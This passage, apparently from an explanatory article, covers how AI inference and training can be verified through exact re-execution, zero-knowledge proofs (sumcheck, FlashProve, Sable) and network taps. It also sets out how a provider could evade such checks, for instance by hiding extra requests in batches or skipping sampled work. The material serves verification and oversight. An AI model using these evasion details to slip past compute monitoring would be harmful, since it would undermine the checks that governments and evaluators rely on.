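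The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts each bit of the output of NVIDIA's L40, L40S, A100 and H100. For one operation, the program uses a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible input. Most of the tests covered single blocks of Qwen 3 4B, a small model, but one covered a pass through all 36 layers. A government that distrusts NVIDIA's chips could therefore check their arithmetic on its own processors, but CPUs are slow, so this best suits occasional checks.

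Exact rounding errors can also help a verifier detect undeclared work that a prover slips into a batch, because the extra request would usually change the rounding of the declared ones. But in Cankaya's measurements, a batch of four sometimes gave the same numbers as a batch of five, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. A prover could hide extra requests in those cases, so the verifier would still have to account for the cluster's GPU-hours.

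Developers can also remove the dependence on batch size. An earlier attempt reduced a server's speed by about 20 per cent, according to Cankaya, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own routines. More radically, developers can calculate only with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) reports identical output hashes on a CPU and a GPU, and with one processor thread and with sixteen.

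None of this helps a verifier that cannot obtain the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that re-execution also requires the full prompt and the seed, and that customers of a closed model lack all three.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

without revealing w. For an AI model, C is the calculation, x is what the verifier may see (such as the prompt and a commitment to the weights), and y is the answer. The secret w contains the weights and every intermediate result. If the prompt and the answer are also confidential, they can move into w, with only their hashes left public.

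Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual way to turn a model into equations.

1. The prover converts the model's fractions to whole numbers.
2. It writes each addition and multiplication as an equation. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12.
3. Some functions in a model are awkward to write this way. For these, both sides use a table of permitted pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.
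4. The prover runs the model, records all the intermediate results and commits to them.
5. The verifier sends random challenges, and the prover's answers show whether the equations hold.

Checking every equation would take as long as running the model. A protocol called sumcheck avoids this. Suppose that one step of a model multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the secret weights 3 and 2, and the prover claims that the total is 3 · 4 + 2 · 5 = 22. Each pair of numbers defines a line:

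w(X) = 3 − X, which is 3 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1

v(X) = 4 + X, which is 4 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1.

The prover sends their product, p(X) = 12 − X − X². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 12 + 10 = 22 and then picks a random point, say 7. The prover uses its commitments to show that w(7) = −4 and v(7) = 11. Their product is −44, which equals p(7), so the verifier accepts.

A prover that claimed 23 would need a different formula. It could send 12 − X², which passes the first test because 12 + 11 = 23, but gives −37 at 7 instead of −44. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at two points at most, and a real verifier picks from far more points than that, about 2¹²⁴ in one recent system. For longer sums, the protocol halves the problem in each round, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds.

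The prover usually derives the challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, so it has no practical way to pick convenient ones. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later without contacting the prover.

The values −4 and 11 in the example reveal something about the secret numbers, so a zero-knowledge system hides them behind random values. A system that skips this step still proves that the answer is correct, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights. Solberg (2026) estimates in *Sable* that about 20,000 proofs from one such system would leak a model's weights.

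### From 15 minutes to 72 times the normal cost

Proofs take a lot of computing resources, partly because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers while proof systems use 31- to 256-bit ones, and partly because a proof has to cover every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light retraining for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

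In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems handle larger models much faster.

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | A100 | 2.6 |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 |
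| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100 | about 110 |

Anthropic and partners in academia and industry developed FlashProve and published its code on 2 November. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its usual rate. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, which reduces the computation required.

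Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving still took 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was the GPU time for reading prompts. Writing text takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio for a complete service may be lower. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but Solberg compares it with a whole-number version of the model on Sable's own software, so the two ratios do not show which system is more efficient. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

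Attestable's figure has the weakest support. As of 12 August, the company had published nothing that would let outsiders repeat its tests or review its security, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

Checking a proof is much easier than making one. A FlashProve proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in 17 seconds. The provider also has to spend 39 minutes committing to the model, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. The Lean proofs do not cover the fast program that most people would use to check replies, though it agreed with a slower Lean version on every test.

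### What a valid proof leaves open

The whole-number model in a proof differs slightly from the floating-point model that companies usually serve. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software. None of them matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number version at every word. This is unsurprising, because each word is another chance for the two versions to differ. If they disagree at 7 per cent of positions, and the disagreements are independent, a 50-token reply has only about a 3 per cent chance of matching throughout. An honest company that served the floating-point version would therefore fail an exact check nearly every time.

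The company could serve the whole-number version instead, at some loss of quality. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions and predicted text somewhat less well. On two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. Companies might accept that loss for an approved model, but they would have to rebuild their services around it.

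Song's FlashProve-Next takes the opposite approach and leaves the ordinary software unchanged. It records the server's floating-point calculations, and a background program later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within a permitted rounding error. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces. But the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would require 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315, and each proof would take 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so it is far from ready for frontier models.

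Most systems also reveal the model's architecture. FlashProve, for example, hides the weights but not the architecture, which a company may consider just as secret. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts replies the provider has cut short and does not check random sampling. Sable covers whole replies of up to 16,384 tokens, including the sampling and where the model stopped, but it suits only models whose weights are already public.

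Anthropic suggests that evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the public is getting the model they tested. The Gemini pilot lacked this link between the tested model and the public one. Anthropic's announcement also mentions checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). Compliance is much harder to check, because a proof, like an attestation, gives no evidence about undeclared work. It also does not show which machine did the declared work, or when.

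### Proofs for training runs

The two governments want to know how much computation went into a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a training certificate, but one that proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation this method needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. That makes it efficient, but it also means the certificate contains no evidence of how many operations the training used.

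Proving each training step would provide that evidence, but the proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of light retraining for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Full training of a frontier model involves very many steps, each far larger than these.

In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposed a five-part procedure for proving only random samples and tying them to evidence from network taps.

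1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the training procedure, the data and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, while taps hash the messages between servers.
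4. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer repeats that step on its own GPUs and produces a proof that the chosen entries are correct and match the earlier hashes.
5. Each proof also carries a running total of operations.

If F(t) is the total after step t and f(t) the number of operations in that step, the proof program enforces

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t) ≤ L,

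where L is the limit declared in advance. The verifier would learn that the run stayed below L without seeing the model's design.

The scheme needs the taps because without them the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. Sampling keeps the computation needed for the proofs manageable. If one per cent of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 4,605 would miss all the errors with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. Unlike most earlier systems, this one would check the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

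Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of the increase comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on a smaller model and eight H100s. This partly answers the LessWrong critic who doubted that training could be reproduced exactly. But some clusters also split individual layers among the GPUs in a server, and current software for doing this repeatably loses 64 to 89 per cent of the bandwidth.

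Storage limits how far back the auditor can look. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, and the cost estimate assumes the developer keeps only the last 100 steps. To answer a question in December about early November, the developer would have to keep everything or save regular checkpoints from which it could repeat the training exactly.

The proposal forecasts a deployable proof of concept in about three years, around mid-2029, and lists 13 problems researchers have to solve first.

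| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | Make each multiplication cheaper to prove; replace entry-by-entry sampling with an algebraic check; prove backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights |
| Repeatable training | Write a repeatable attention routine that costs under 5 per cent; support different chip designs |
| Outside evidence | Build an open-hardware tap that keeps up with the network; match network traffic to the model's data; cover traffic inside a server; distinguish hardware errors from cheating |
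| Wider coverage | Include models that use only part of their weights for each token; reinforcement learning; training across several sites; automatic translation of training code |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the riskiest item to be backpropagation, the calculation of how to change each weight. They say nobody has proved it in zero knowledge at that modest scale. They presumably mean in floating-point arithmetic, since they also cite whole-number systems that have done it for larger models. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

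The three-year estimate also applies only to the simplest kind of training. Many of the largest models now use only part of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. A prover could shift its computation to a kind of training that the proofs do not yet cover.

### Checking a sample instead of everything

If the verifier wanted every answer checked, re-execution would be the clear choice. For every 100 GPUs running a model, re-execution would need about 100 more, while generating zero-knowledge proofs at FlashProve's rate would need about 7,200.

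Sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. The MIRI design needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover that falsifies one record in a thousand. A single H100 could produce 3,000 FlashProve proofs of 1,024 tokens each in under eight hours. With Sable, 3,000 proofs for 4,096-token requests would cost about $192. Re-execution would be cheaper still, but it needs a guarded room with three separate computer clusters, which would cost far more than one GPU. For a model of this size, proofs could therefore be the cheaper method overall. The taps would still be needed, because the prover would have to commit to all its records before learning which ones the verifier will pick.

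Re-execution is still more practical than a proof in two ways. It works with the software that companies already use, and the computers in the room can check whether the text of a request breaks a rule. A proof can include such a check only if both sides have agreed on a program for it, such as a public classifier, and have also turned that program into equations. TEEs can replace both methods and need less computation, if the two sides trust the chip.

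A proof is also useful in a dispute. If the two governments' computers in the room produce different results, a third country has to decide whose equipment to trust. It could instead check a proof on its own laptop, even years later, without seeing the model.
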